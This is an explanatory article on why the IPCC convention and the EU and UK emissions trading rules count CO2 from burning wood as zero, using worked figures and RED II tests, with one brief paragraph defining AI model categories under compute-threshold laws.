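# Counting wood burning as zero carbon: how an exemption by definition works, and which AI models are exempted the same way

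## How burning wood came to be counted as zero

Biomass energy is heat or electricity from burning recently living material, mostly wood. The European Union and the United Kingdom class it as renewable. Power stations there report zero tonnes of carbon dioxide (CO2) from wood that meets certain conditions and need no emission permits for it, although burning it releases CO2. Giving a fuel an emission factor of zero is called zero-rating. The practice goes back to an accounting convention that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, adopted in November 1994. The convention was part of a method for compiling national greenhouse gas inventories, which list the gases each country emits and removes from the air.

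Zero-rating is an exemption by definition, meaning that a rule-maker leaves something out of a rule because of its category, without measuring the harm it does. Such an exemption may be sound or may be a loophole, and the wording alone seldom shows which. For wood, that depends on what happens in the forest and on who records it.

### Carbon in a managed forest

A growing tree takes CO2 out of the air and keeps the carbon, which makes up about half the dry weight of wood. When the wood burns or rots, the carbon goes back into the air as CO2. Scientists call this biogenic CO2 to distinguish it from the CO2 from burning coal, oil and gas.

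Foresters usually manage a forest as a patchwork of stands of different ages. Suppose a forest has forty stands, and each year the forester fells and replants the one that has reached forty years. The growing stands together take up about as much carbon that year as the felled stand held, so the forest supplies wood every year while its stock of carbon stays level. This is why wood is considered carbon neutral, and the idea has some merit. Burning coal adds carbon to the air that had been underground for hundreds of millions of years. In the land-use chapter of its 2014 assessment, *Agriculture, Forestry and Other Land Use (AFOLU)*, the IPCC described the warming from fossil fuels as nearly permanent, whereas the direct warming from bioenergy is temporary as long as the land's carbon stocks do not run down.

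None of this changes how much CO2 is released when wood burns. In *Demand and Supply in Selected EU Member States* (2018), Chatham House used the reported emissions of Drax, a large British power station, to calculate that a tonne of wood pellets contains roughly 480 kg of carbon. Each carbon atom combines with two oxygen atoms as it burns, which multiplies its weight by 44/12, so the tonne of pellets gives off about 1.76 tonnes of CO2. Solid wood fuels emit 109.6 grams of CO2 per megajoule of heat, according to Finnish statistics that Chatham House cites. Hard coal emits roughly 95 grams and natural gas about 56. Wood emits more than coal partly because its carbon is already bound to some oxygen and so has less energy left to release, and partly because some of the heat from damp wood goes into boiling off its water. The Environmental Paper Network, in *How UNFCCC carbon accounting has created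 a biomass delusion* (2023), wrote that wood emits at least as much CO2 as coal per unit of energy, and usually more. The network is a campaign group, but the IPCC's 2014 chapter similarly puts the gross emissions from burning biomass as roughly equal to those from burning fossil fuels.

Any climate benefit therefore has to come from the land. According to the same chapter, bioenergy cuts emissions only if plants and soils take up more carbon than they otherwise would have, so the right comparison is between the flow of carbon with the bioenergy and the flow without it. The flow without it depends on the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the trees, the land and the energy supply if nobody had burned the wood. The forty-stand forest's carbon stock is level from year to year, but that doesn't show whether the stock is higher or lower than it would have been without the harvest.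 If the forester had left the old stands alone, they might have gone on growing, and the forest would now hold more carbon. If the owner had had no buyer for the wood, they might have cleared the land for pasture, and it would now hold less.

### Two accounts for one tonne

Countries compile their inventories by sector. The energy sector covers burning fuel. The land sector covers the carbon that forests, soils and crops gain and lose; official texts call it LULUCF, or AFOLU when it is combined with agriculture. Wood burned as fuel falls under both sectors, so a country could count the same tonne of carbon twice, once when the wood is harvested and again when it is burned.

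The IPCC's *Greenhouse Gas Inventory Reporting Instructions* (1995) count the CO2 from wood in the forest figures instead of the energy total. The compiler of a national inventory works out how much carbon the country's forests gained by growing and how much they lost to felling. Felled wood counts as CO2 released straight away, because the compiler must assume that it burns or decays within a year of harvest, in the same country. The compiler also calculates the CO2 from all the wood that power stations, factories and households burned, but lists it in the energy tables as an information item, outside the total. Methane and nitrous oxide from the same fires do go into the energy total, since regrowing trees do not take those gases back.

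The invented figures below describe a country that burns all the wood it fells and whose forests absorb 10 million tonnes of CO2 a year as they grow. A minus sign means CO2 leaving the air.

| Million tonnes of CO2 | Fells and burns 8 | Fells and burns 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Land sector (growth and felling) | −2 | +2 |
| Energy sector | 0 | 0 |
| Information item | 8 | 12 |
| National total from wood | −2 | +2 |

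In both columns the national total matches what the air gained or lost. If the compiler had also added the chimney figure, the first column would show an emission of 6 million tonnes in a year when the air lost 2 million. But the energy line is zero whether the forest is growing or shrinking. If the country closes a coal plant and burns wood instead, its reported energy emissions fall by everything the coal used to emit, and any extra felling appears only in the land sector. The national total is still correct, but the energy line is misleading when someone reads it by itself or applies its zero to a single company.

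The IPCC counts the carbon from burned wood in the forest rather than at the chimney because it considered following changes in the stock of standing trees "the most workable approach" to forest emissions. This method also covers wood that is never sold, such as firewood that villagers gather, but its measurements are weaker. In the same instructions, the IPCC noted that data on fuel combustion are generally better than data on land use, and it preferred three-year averages for land where one year would do in most other sectors. A power station can calculate its CO2 from its fuel deliveries, but the convention records the CO2 from wood in the less certain land-use account.

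When wood is traded internationally, the harvest and the burning happen in different countries. If an American forest supplies a British power station, the carbon loss belongs in the American land sector, and Britain's total includes none of the CO2 from burning the wood. Pulles, Gillenwater and Radunsky (2022), in *CO2 emissions from biomass combustion*, note that including the CO2 in Britain's total as well would count it twice worldwide. They add that the convention dates from a time when countries were expected to burn mostly their own biomass. Now that industrial volumes cross borders, they find that its assumptions are beginning to cause material inaccuracies in national figures, as distinct from the global total. Gillenwater wrote in reply to a reader that, for a country that burns its own wood, the main issue is whether the estimates of carbon stocks on land are accurate.

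### What the IPCC did and did not claim

The IPCC has said that the convention does not establish that wood is carbon neutral. A footnote in its 2014 chapter attributes that belief to "a misunderstanding of the guidelines" for inventories. The IPCC explains there that compilers of the energy tables treat biomass use as equal to regrowth and record any departure from that in the land sector. On this account, neutrality holds if countries count land-use change in their inventories for the bioenergy they produce themselves, and someone has to check that they do.

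The 1995 instructions gave the misunderstanding some support. They describe a simple cross-check on national figures, built from fossil fuel supply alone, and justify leaving biomass out of it by "the sustainable nature of biofuels". Elsewhere they say more carefully that CO2 from biomass "may not be net emissions" if the harvest is sustainable, and that if felling outruns regrowth, the difference will appear as a loss in the land sector. Chatham House, a London policy institute, separates two arguments that the instructions combine. The first is that regrowth balances the carbon that burning releases, which can be false of a particular forest. The second is that even if regrowth falls short, the land sector records the loss. This argument holds when a forest is shrinking, but fails if the land account has gaps.

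The 1995 instructions rely outright on regrowth in one place. Compilers note the CO2 from savanna fires and from burning crop waste in the field but leave it out of the total, on the assumption that the next year's grass or the next crop will take up about the same amount. That regrowth takes about a year, while a felled stand of trees needs decades.

Defenders of bioenergy rely on the bookkeeping argument. *The use of biomass for climate change mitigation* (2020) rejects the charge that inventories contain a loophole, because countries report every forest harvest, whatever its purpose, as a CO2 emission in the land sector. This correctly describes the inventory rules. Chatham House, in *Impacts on the Global Climate* (2017), is also right to call the treatment of biomass as neutral at the point of combustion "essentially an artefact" of the IPCC's approach to reporting and accounting. The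 zero in the energy table refers readers to the land-sector table and gives no information about the forest.

### Three reasons for a zero, and four questions

A zero may mean that someone measured a quantity and found it negligible. The IPCC's revised guidelines of 2006 allow something close to this. Under *Reporting Guidance and Tables* (Sanz Sánchez, Bhattacharya and Mareckova, 2006), a country may skip a source if collecting the data would take effort out of proportion to an insignificant emission. The country must list the source, justify the omission by the likely size of the emission, and mark the cell "not estimated".

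A zero may also mean that the emissions are counted in another account. The 2006 guidelines label this "included elsewhere", and the compiler should say where. Burning wood counts as zero for this reason. Sanz Sánchez and colleagues assign the CO2 from burning biomass for energy to the land sector, as part of the net change in carbon stocks.

A rule-maker can also simply declare a category exempt. Fuel for international shipping and aviation is close to this in the inventories. Countries report its emissions separately from their national totals, so no country's total includes them. Course material from the Greenhouse Gas Management Institute, which trains inventory compilers, covers these fuels and biomass one after the other, and the CO2 from both is left out of the national total. The totals alone don't show that the omitted biomass CO2 has a matching entry in the land sector, while the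 omitted shipping and aviation CO2 has none.

The reason behind a zero can also change when somebody copies it. Suppose a law gives wood an emission factor of zero, and the wood comes from a country whose land account is patchy or has no target attached to it. The zero looks the same as before, but the account that justified it is missing, and what remains is an exemption by definition. Four questions bring this out, for wood or for anything else that a rule leaves out:

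1. Does another account count it?
2. Is that account complete, and does it bind anyone?
3. Does anyone still record the exempted quantity?
4. What would bring it back under the rule?

Under the IPCC convention, the answer to the first question is clearly yes. The second is harder because it tests both whether emissions are reported and whether reporting them has consequences. A country can report its emissions completely and still face no consequences if it has no target or if its target leaves those emissions out. Chatham House considers it rational to have counted the carbon in only one of the two sectors, and attributes the problem to the different ways countries account for emissions in each. A tonne left out of the energy sector is not necessarily counted in the land sector.

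The convention does well on the third question, because countries still report the quantity as an information item. According to Chatham House, the countries in Annex I of the UN climate convention (broadly, the industrialised ones) emitted 985 million tonnes of CO2 from biomass in 2014. Solid biomass accounted for an estimated 781 million tonnes of that, equivalent to 5.6 per cent of those countries' CO2 emissions from all sources. The item is very large in some countries. Finland reported 40.0 million tonnes of CO2 from energy in 2015, and another 37.2 million from solid biomass outside that total.

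The records are less precise than such figures suggest. In its 2012 report, the United Kingdom used a factor of 1,400 kg of CO2 per tonne of wood. Two years later, Chatham House notes, it was using 1,055 kg for power stations, 1,416 kg for homes and 1,767 kg for other industry. Differences in moisture may explain part of the spread. The figures may also get less scrutiny because they are left out of the total.

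When felling exceeds forest growth, the inventory automatically counts the excess as an emission. That emission is recorded in the land sector of the country that felled the trees, never under the power station that burned them. This convention alone therefore gives whoever chose the fuel no reason to care which forest it came from.

Legislators now also use categories to regulate artificial intelligence. An AI model is essentially a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a developer adjusts by training on data. Several laws define which models are subject to legal duties, and some of them set a threshold based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A fine-tune is a model made by training an existing model further, usually with a small fraction of the original compute. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can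 download, run and alter. A biological AI model is one trained mainly on biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences.

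## Reading the rule: where European and British law writes the zero

The IPCC convention applies to governments compiling inventories and puts no duty on power stations. Burning wood became free of carbon charges when legislators copied the convention's zero for wood into emissions trading law. Power stations and factories in the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) must hand in a permit for each tonne of CO2 they report. The EU ETS exempts wood through its calculation rules, its definitions and its list of who has to take part.

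### The sentence in the annex

The oldest wording is in Annex IV of the European Union's *Directive 2003/87/EC* (2003), which set up the EU's emissions trading system. Operators calculate their emissions by multiplying the amount of fuel burned by an emission factor and by an oxidation factor, which corrects for carbon left unburned. A later line reads, "The emission factor for biomass shall be zero." The annex attached no condition about the forest or the country of harvest, and did not mention the land sector.

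The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2066* (2018) sets out the detailed rules for operators. Article 38 originally repeated the unconditional zero and applied it to mixed fuels. The operator first works out a "preliminary" emission factor, which covers all the carbon in the fuel, and then multiplies it by the fossil share. The British government's guidance for operators, *UKETS03 MRR* (2025), gives waste wood panels as an example. Burning them releases 122 grams of CO2 per megajoule, but 95 per cent of their carbon comes from wood and only the glue is fossil, so the operator reports about 6 grams. The preliminary factor is useful to anyone checking the exemption because it records the full emissions.

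The broad definition of biomass covers "the biodegradable fraction of products, waste and residues from biological origin", a phrase the ETS rules share with EU renewable energy law. The 2018 regulation excludes peat and xylite, a by-product of mining brown coal. Sawdust that might soon have rotted qualifies, as does the trunk of an old oak that might have stood for decades more.

Annex I of the directive lists the activities that the system covers, including burning fuel in plants with more than 20 megawatts (MW) of thermal input, the rate at which a plant can take in fuel energy. The consolidated text (European Union, 2024) excludes any installation where qualifying biomass has caused more than 95 per cent of greenhouse gas emissions on average over five years. This test works only if the CO2 from wood is counted at its real value, because at zero it would add nothing to the biomass share.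 The operator of an excluded installation files no emissions report under the system, so the ETS records no longer show that plant's CO2, though it still belongs in the national inventory's information item.

The zero also limits the scope of the EU's newer trading system for fuels used in buildings and road transport. That system leaves out fuels "for which the emission factor is zero".

### How the zero acquired conditions

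A separate law, the Renewable Energy Directive (RED), determines which energy counts as renewable. Its 2009 version set sustainability criteria, which are conditions on harvesting and supply-chain emissions, for liquid fuels made from biomass but not for solid wood. *Directive (EU) 2018/2001* (2018), known as RED II, extended the criteria to solid and gaseous fuels. In December 2020 the European Commission aligned the ETS monitoring rules with RED II, according to the opening recital of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/388* (2022). The sentence in Annex IV changed later and now sets the factor at zero only for biomass that "complies with the sustainability criteria and greenhouse gas emission-saving criteria" of RED II. The latest revision, *Directive (EU) 2023/2413* (2023), known as RED III, still lists biomass beside wind and solar power as renewable energy.

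The criteria are in Article 29 of RED II. Paragraphs 2 to 5 protect land such as primary forest, wetland and peatland from farming for fuel. Paragraph 6 covers wood from forests. It requires the country of harvest to have and enforce laws ensuring that harvesting is legal, felled areas regenerate, protected areas stay protected, loggers limit damage to soil and biodiversity, and the forest keeps its long-term capacity to produce wood.

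Paragraph 7 is about the land-sector account. The country of harvest must belong to the Paris Agreement. It must also have either a climate pledge that counts changes in carbon stock from harvesting, or laws that conserve carbon stocks together with evidence that its land sector does not emit more than it removes. An operator that cannot show this for the country can instead prove that managers of the sourcing area maintain its carbon stocks over the long term. The drafters evidently knew that the zero depends on the land-sector account, but paragraph 7 mostly tests countries and sourcing areas, and it sets no minimum for how demanding the pledge must be.

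Paragraph 10 sets the greenhouse gas saving test, and paragraph 11 adds efficiency requirements for large electricity-only plants. The law firm CMS's *Zero-rating in European emissions trading as a decarbonisation option* lists paragraphs 2 to 7 and 10, but not 11, as the provisions an ETS operator must satisfy. An inefficient plant can therefore fail paragraph 11, which governs whether its output counts as renewable, and still report zero CO2.

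According to the European Commission's non-binding guidance, *Biomass and other zero-rating under the EU ETS* (2025), operators must treat wood like a fossil fuel and hand in permits for it if it fails the criteria or they cannot produce evidence that it meets them. Wood automatically counts as zero carbon where RED II sets no criteria. This covers wood that a factory uses as a chemical raw material, and wood burned in plants below the directive's size limit, which was 20 MW for solid fuels in RED II and is 7.5 MW in RED III.

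The evidence that biomass qualifies for the zero consists of documents, usually certificates from a voluntary scheme that auditors check. A laboratory can distinguish wood from fossil carbon by measuring carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon that decayed long ago in coal and oil. But the European Commission notes that no laboratory analysis can show whether biomass qualifies for the zero. Pellets from a well-managed plantation and from a cleared old forest may be chemically the same, so applying the rule correctly depends on accurate documents.

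### From biomass to "zero-rated fuels"

Until recently sustainable biomass was the only fuel with a zero factor in the ETS. In 2024 the Commission amended the monitoring regulation and opened zero-rating to other fuels that meet certain criteria. CMS gives the starting date as 1 January 2025, with important parts applying retroactively from the start of 2024. Zero-rating now also covers:

- renewable fuels of non-biological origin, such as diesel made from captured CO2 and hydrogen produced with renewable electricity;
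- recycled carbon fuels, made from fossil waste or industrial waste gases;
- synthetic low-carbon fuels, whose energy comes from hydrogen that is low-carbon but not renewable.

The Commission describes zero-rating as a measure against double counting. This fits synthetic low-carbon fuels well, because the CO2 in them must come from an installation that has already handed in permits for it, unless that CO2 was itself zero-rated. Charging the fuel's user would therefore normally mean that the same carbon was paid for twice. The carbon in wood is instead counted in a government's land-sector inventory, and the forest owner hands in no ETS permits for it, so charging the power station for burning wood would not make anyone in the ETS pay twice.

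The amendment also improved the records. The European Union now has operators report both the zero-rated and the non-zero-rated carbon in these fuels as memo items, much like the information item in national inventories. The exempted quantity is therefore still recorded for plants that remain in the system.

### Solid wood in the UK ETS

Britain left the EU system and started its own, the UK ETS, in January 2021. It kept the EU's 2018 monitoring regulation but disregards amendments adopted after 11 November 2020. The Commission adopted an amendment on 14 December 2020 that tied the zero to RED II, so Britain did not carry it over.

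Under *UKETS03 MRR*, published in February 2025, solid and gaseous biomass do not have to meet any sustainability criteria to count as zero. The example of the wood panels gives the reason: "wood, which is solid, and therefore no sustainability criteria are applicable". Operators who burn bioliquids for energy must show that the fuels meet the criteria of the 2009 Renewable Energy Directive, unless the operators hold the lighter permit for hospitals and small emitters.

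The rule depends on whether the fuel is a liquid. An operator must treat a bioliquid made from crops grown on cleared primary forest as fossil fuel, but reports zero for pellets made from the trunks felled in that same forest. Tallow, an animal fat that is solid at room temperature, counts as a bioliquid under the guidance because it is liquid when it burns, so it must pass the greenhouse gas test. The distinction survives from 2009, when the EU had written criteria only for liquids, and has no climate rationale.

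Britain's subsidy schemes for renewable electricity set sustainability criteria for wood. A power station that failed to meet them could lose subsidy, but under the 2025 guidance it would still report zero CO2 from the wood.

The British rule is stricter on gas. An EU operator can buy biogas that a producer feeds into the same grid and report zero for an equal amount of the gas it burns. UK ETS operators cannot use certificates from their supplier to report zero in this way.

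### The saving test, term by term

In the EU, wood must also pass the greenhouse gas saving test. Annex VI of RED II gives the formula for a biomass fuel's emissions, in grams of CO2 equivalent per megajoule. CO2 equivalent expresses methane and nitrous oxide as the amount of CO2 with a comparable warming effect.

E = e_ec + e_l + e_p + e_td + e_u − e_sca − e_ccs − e_ccr

| Term | What it covers |
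|---|---|
| e_ec | Growing, felling, collecting and storing the raw material, but not the CO2 that the trees absorb |
| e_l | Carbon lost through a change of land use, spread over 20 years |
| e_p | Processing, such as drying wood and pressing pellets |
| e_td | Transport and distribution |
| e_u | Burning the fuel: methane and nitrous oxide count, CO2 is zero |
| e_sca | Deduction for soil carbon gained through better farming |
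| e_ccs | Deduction for supply-chain CO2 captured and stored underground |
| e_ccr | Deduction for CO2 captured and used in place of fossil CO2 |

The second zero is in e_u, where point 13 of the annex's methodology sets the CO2 from burning biomass fuels at zero, whichever forest they come from. The land-use term e_l does not make up for this, because it applies only when land changes use, such as when a forest becomes a field. If an owner fells a forest more heavily but it remains a forest, the formula leaves out the carbon it loses. Treetops and branches, which the directive treats as residues, also count as having no emissions before collection.

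The operator of an electricity plant then divides E by the plant's efficiency, the share of the fuel's energy that becomes electricity. The result, EC, is the emissions per MJ of electricity:

saving = (183 − EC) / 183

The 183 is the fossil fuel comparator, which represents emissions from the fossil power replaced, in grams per MJ of electricity. It does not fall as a country's electricity becomes cleaner.

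For example, if pellets have supply-chain emissions of 15 grams per MJ and the plant is 40 per cent efficient, the electricity's emissions are 37.5 grams per MJ (15 / 0.40). That is a saving of 79.5 per cent against the comparator of 183. *UKETS03 MRR* gives the default factor for CO2 from burning wood as 112 tonnes per terajoule, or 112 grams per MJ. Adding this combustion CO2 brings the total to 127 grams per MJ of fuel and 317.5 grams per MJ of electricity, about 73 per cent above the comparator.

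The directive also sets default values for operators who do not calculate their own. The table below applies the plant's 40 per cent efficiency to the defaults for pellets made from tree trunks and transported between 2,500 and 10,000 km.

| Pellets | Supply chain, g per MJ of fuel | Saving with combustion CO2 at zero | Result with combustion CO2 counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 15 | 80% | 73% above comparator |
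| Dried with natural gas | 36 | 51% | 102% above |
| Dried with wood, grid electricity | 20 | 73% | 80% above |
| Dried and powered with wood | 8 | 89% | 64% above |

The saving ranges from 51 to 89 per cent for the same kind of wood carried the same distance. The difference comes from the energy the pellet mill uses. Part of that difference comes from the zero, because when a mill burns wood instead of gas to dry its pellets, the rule counts that CO2 as zero too. The test is a reasonable way to compare supply chains, but it cannot show whether burning the wood reduces the carbon in the air.

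The last column adds the 112 grams of combustion CO2 that the formula assumes, for every forest, regrowth or avoided decay will cancel. This column doesn't measure the net effect on the climate either, because it leaves out regrowth and what would have happened without the burning.

This makes the condition in the ETS partly circular. An operator may set the emission factor at zero if the wood passes the saving test, and the wood can pass because the test already counts its combustion CO2 as zero. In every row above, the wood would fail if the test counted all 112 grams and gave no credit for growth.

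RED II required a saving of 70 per cent from plants that started operating between 2021 and 2025, and 80 per cent from those starting in 2026 or later. It set no saving threshold for older plants producing electricity or heat from solid biomass. RED III applies the 80 per cent threshold to plants that started after 20 November 2023, and extends it in stages to larger plants that were already running. The plant in the illustration saves 79.5 per cent, so it would fail if it were new, but it would just pass at 41 per cent efficiency.

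### What the zero is worth to an operator

That half a percentage point determines whether the operator pays for all of the wood's CO2 or none of it. At 40 per cent efficiency, 112 grams per MJ of fuel comes to about 1,008 kg of CO2 per megawatt-hour of electricity. The zero therefore saves the operator about one permit per megawatt-hour, or about €70 at an illustrative price of €70 a permit. A hard coal plant of the same efficiency, at 95 grams per MJ of fuel, would need about 0.86 permits per megawatt-hour, so without the zero, wood would cost more in permits than coal. The European Commission expects that operators will not willingly buy biomass that fails the criteria.

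An operator who passes the test also hands in no permits for the emissions from harvesting, pelleting and shipping the wood. Those emissions, 15 grams in the illustration, help to decide whether the wood qualifies.

Fuels must also comply with Article 29 to count towards national and EU renewable energy targets and to qualify for financial support (Jörß, Emele and colleagues, 2022, *Challenges for the accounting of emerging negative and zero/low emission technologies*). A government that wants to meet its target therefore has a reason to favour these fuels, and may pay operators to use them, in addition to what the operators save on permits.

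When wood fails the criteria, the ETS counts its CO2 as fossil, but the national inventory still leaves it out of the energy total. EU law also sets governments targets for emissions outside the ETS. Officials calculate these emissions roughly by subtracting ETS emissions from the inventory total. Jörß and colleagues warn that failing wood would distort this calculation, because the subtraction would remove CO2 that was never in the total and make the country's other emissions look lower than they are.

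## Checking whether the carbon is counted in the land sector

Counting emissions from burning wood as zero at the power station depends on someone recording the lost carbon in the land sector and answering for it. In October 2009, Timothy Searchinger of Princeton University and twelve co-authors argued in *Science* that climate law had adopted the zero without this land-sector accounting.

Searchinger and his co-authors did not object to the convention in national reporting. Nearly every country reports emissions from both land and energy to the UN climate convention. If a country in Southeast Asia clears forest for palm oil and Europeans burn the oil as biodiesel, Europe can leave out the exhaust CO2 because the Asian country reports the carbon that the forest lost. Counting the exhaust as zero fails under a cap, a legal limit on total emissions, if the cap covers energy but not land. The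 Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that limited developed countries' emissions, had this gap because it set no limits for developing countries, and its special rules on forest management let developed countries cancel out land-use emissions of their own. Searchinger's team found the same gap in the EU ETS and in a climate bill that the US House of Representatives passed in 2009 but that never became law.

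Suppose regulators issue permits for 100 million tonnes of CO2 a year, and coal plants use 20 million of them. If the plants switch to wood, they need no permits, and other companies can buy the spare 20 million and use them to burn fossil fuel. If they do, fossil emissions stay at 100 million tonnes, and the wood adds roughly 23 million, based on the Finnish emission factors for wood and coal and assuming equal efficiency. Regrowing forest may absorb that CO2 later, but the number of permits doesn't depend on it. Regulators can stop other companies from using the spare permits by cancelling them or lowering the cap, but that takes a separate decision.

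According to Searchinger, bioenergy cuts emissions only if producing it captures carbon beyond what the land would have captured anyway. Fast-growing grass on unproductive land and wood waste that would soon have rotted can both do this. Harvesting an existing forest for electricity adds carbon to the air even if the forest's carbon stock stays level, because that stock would otherwise have grown.

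The article cited two modelling studies of what could happen if governments applied the error worldwide. In the first, limiting CO2 in the air to 450 parts per million led bioenergy crops to replace virtually all the world's natural forests and savannahs by 2065. The clearing released up to 37 billion tonnes of CO2 a year, comparable to all human emissions in 2009. The second study, which considered only economics, found that bioenergy could displace 59 per cent of natural forest cover and release an extra 9 billion tonnes of CO2 a year while governments recorded a 50 per cent "cut" in emissions by 2050. Many governments protect forests by law, so these numbers are better evidence of how strong the incentive to clear forests is than of what would happen.

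The remedy was to count CO2 at every chimney and exhaust pipe, whatever the fuel, and then credit biomass with any additional carbon its production captured. A cap on all land-use emissions would also work in theory, but the paper described it as extremely hard in practice, because nobody can measure all those emissions or fully separate human causes from natural ones such as fire.

*Challenges for Bioenergy Emission Accounting*, a reply by Kline, Dale and Grainger, agrees that accounting needs to be more comprehensive. But it predicts that the remedy would make matters worse by adding complexity and uncertainty to the calculations, and it calls for practical, verifiable solutions. This is a fair objection to the credit, because someone would have to estimate what the land would have captured without the bioenergy and decide whether to count the growth of trees that an owner planted decades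 ago in the hope of selling the wood. It is a weak objection to counting CO2 at the chimney, because operators can calculate that from their fuel deliveries. The existing rule has the same uncertainty about forests, but leaves it in the land-sector account, where operators don't have to deal with it.

IEA Bioenergy, a research collaboration under the International Energy Agency, calls "carbon neutral" an unhelpful term because people use it to mean different things. It says most wood burned for energy consists of by-products and residues such as sawdust, bark, thinnings, treetops and diseased trees, and that burning these has typically helped the climate in the short term. It advises against burning high-quality trunks from slow-growing forests, or felling entire forests for energy. It says this rarely happens, because sawmills pay more for good trunks than energy companies can. That may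 well be true of good trunks, but IEA Bioenergy also wants low-grade trunks to remain eligible, and sawmills do not compete for those in the same way. Searchinger and IEA Bioenergy therefore agree that the benefit depends on the wood, but the emission factor is zero for all wood that qualifies.

### One tonne from the US South to a British boiler

A tonne of pellets that a mill in Georgia makes from local pine gives off about 1.76 tonnes of CO2 when a British power station burns it. The table follows the emissions from forest to boiler.

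| Step | Account that should record the CO2 | Does an international target cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Felling the pine | US land sector, as lost forest carbon | No, not since January 2026 |
| Fuel for logging machines and the mill | US energy sector | No, not since January 2026 |
| Fuel for the ship | Listed apart from every national total | No |
| Burning the pellets | Information item in the British inventory | No, it is outside the British total |

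The American land sector should show a loss at least as large as the carbon in the pellets, but the inventory has no separate entry for this tonne because compilers estimate the carbon in the country's forests from sample plots. American forests as a whole gain more carbon than they lose, so the felling only makes the reported net gain slightly smaller. The national figure may still be accurate.

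Recording the carbon in the land sector does not necessarily bind a country to limit it. Under the Paris Agreement, each country sets its own pledge and no outside body can enforce it. The American pledge covered net emissions, including forests. The United States gave notice of withdrawal in January 2025 and left the agreement a year later. It must still report its emissions while it belongs to the UN climate convention, but the lost carbon no longer counts against a pledge under the agreement.

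Nobody pays for the 1.76 tonnes. The forest owner sells the wood and owes nothing for the carbon. The British operator hands in no permits, and because the UK ETS sets no sustainability criteria for solid wood, nothing that happens in American forests or treaty policy can change that. If the pine had grown in Scotland, the operator would still have paid nothing, but the British government would have had a reason to care about the loss, because it would have counted towards Britain's carbon budgets, the legal limits on the country's net emissions.

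The American withdrawal does matter if a power station in the EU buys the same pellets. One test in Article 29(7) of RED II is whether the country of harvest is a party to the Paris Agreement, and wood from the United States has failed it since January 2026. American pellets can still count as zero carbon, but operators must now use the directive's alternative and prove that managers of the sourcing area maintain its carbon stocks.

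The change also removes the original reason for the zero. While the United States belonged to the agreement and counted harvests towards its pledge, an operator could say that another account included the carbon. Now the operator can say only that the carbon stock in the sourcing area is not falling. This evidence is better in one way, because it covers the forests that supply the mill rather than a whole country. But a stable stock may be lower than it would have been without the harvest, and over a large area, growth in one part can offset heavy felling in another.

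The country-level test was not demanding either. A party to the agreement can pass if it has laws to conserve carbon stocks and its reported land-sector emissions do not exceed its removals. Suppose its forests absorb 10 million tonnes of CO2 a year and it harvests wood whose carbon is equivalent to 8 million tonnes. It could raise the harvest to 10 million and still pass, although its forests would no longer remove any net CO2 from the air.

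### Measuring EU forests against a projection

For wood grown inside the EU, legislators have narrowed the gap that Searchinger described. According to the General Court (2026), the EU's second-highest court, Regulation (EU) 2018/841 (the LULUCF Regulation) requires each government to ensure that emissions do not exceed removals across all its land categories combined, for 2021–2025 and again for 2026–2030.

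The balance uses "accounted" figures. For existing managed forest, officials compare the actual result with a forest reference level, which is a projection of how much CO2 the forest would absorb if foresters went on managing it as they did between 2000 and 2009. The accounted figure is the difference:

accounted emissions = actual net emissions − reference level

Suppose the reference level is −30 million tonnes a year, where the minus sign means that the forest absorbs CO2. If the forest absorbs only 25 million tonnes, the account shows −25 − (−30) = 5 million tonnes of emissions. The government has to make up for these elsewhere, even though the forest is still absorbing carbon. In this respect, the method is stricter than a test of whether the forest is shrinking.

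The account records only departures from the projection, so if the forest absorbs the projected 30 million tonnes, the account shows zero. The forest might have absorbed 40 million had foresters cut less, but the projection already includes felling at the 2000–2009 intensity, including the wood that people burned in those years. The projection also allows for trees getting older. If many stands reach felling age at about the same time, the same management practice produces a larger harvest and a smaller sink, and neither appears in the account because the projection includes both. A government that projects a weak sink gives itself an easier target, so the projections need outside review. New woodland planted elsewhere can also offset a loss in the old forest, since the commitment covers all land categories together.

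The reference level affects how much of the sink's decline counts against the government's commitment, but the national inventory still shows the full sink and its decline.

A 2023 amendment moved away from this method from 2026 onward. It set binding national targets for 2030 based on net removals, without subtracting a projection. Poland asked the Court of Justice to annul the amendment and six other climate laws, arguing that they were mainly fiscal or affected the structure of its energy supply, and so required a unanimous vote of governments. The court dismissed all seven actions on 12 November 2026, according to its press release *Treibhausgasemissionen* (2026). Extra felling in an EU forest now makes a binding target harder to meet, whatever officials had projected. But the target binds the government, and the power station that buys the wood still reports zero. The calculation does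 not include wood from outside the EU.

### The Commission's 2022 reply to campaign groups

In February 2022, seven environmental groups from seven European countries, including Protect the Forest in Sweden and Robin Wood in Germany, challenged the treatment of forests and wood energy in the EU taxonomy, the EU's list of economic activities that count as environmentally sustainable for investors. Protect the Forest and others' *Request for internal review* (2022) asked the European Commission to reconsider its technical criteria for the list. The groups relied on the Aarhus Regulation, which lets environmental organisations ask an EU body to review its own act and go to court if it refuses.

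The Commission refused on 6 July 2022. Booth (2026), in *What the European Commission isn't telling you about bioenergy*, quotes its reply as saying that it is "incorrect to state that bioenergy is assumed 'carbon neutral'" within the EU's climate and energy framework. The Commission wrote that people had often misread the zero as a claim that regrowth always makes up for combustion. It gave mostly practical reasons for the zero in the ETS and RED II, above all that countries already count the carbon in the land sector and should not count it twice.

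The Commission's account agrees with what the IPCC had said about its convention. It also implies that the zero recorded at an EU power station is accurate only if the land sector correctly records the carbon from the wood burned there.

Booth, who wrote for the Partnership for Policy Integrity, an American campaign group, compares the practice to a business that tells a lender it has no debt and offers its sales accounts as proof, though these leave out the mortgage. She also argues that double counting is irrelevant to the ETS, because the ETS exists to cut emissions by pricing them and governments compile their inventories separately. This is persuasive for wood, because charging the power station would not change the national inventory. Booth adds that EU law is selective about double counting, since the saving test in RED II counts emissions from the fossil fuel that companies use to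 produce biomass, even though the energy sector already records them.

Her letter is less fair on another point. It quotes the Commission's statement that paragraphs 6 and 7 of Article 29 "do not address significant climate change mitigation on their own", and presents this as an admission that the sustainability criteria do not help the climate. The General Court's summary of the same passage includes the rest of the Commission's argument, which was that those paragraphs had to be read with the other provisions of Article 29, which require bioenergy to deliver greenhouse gas savings. But because the saving test leaves out the CO2 from burning, it cannot make up for what paragraphs 6 and 7 lack.

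### What the General Court decided

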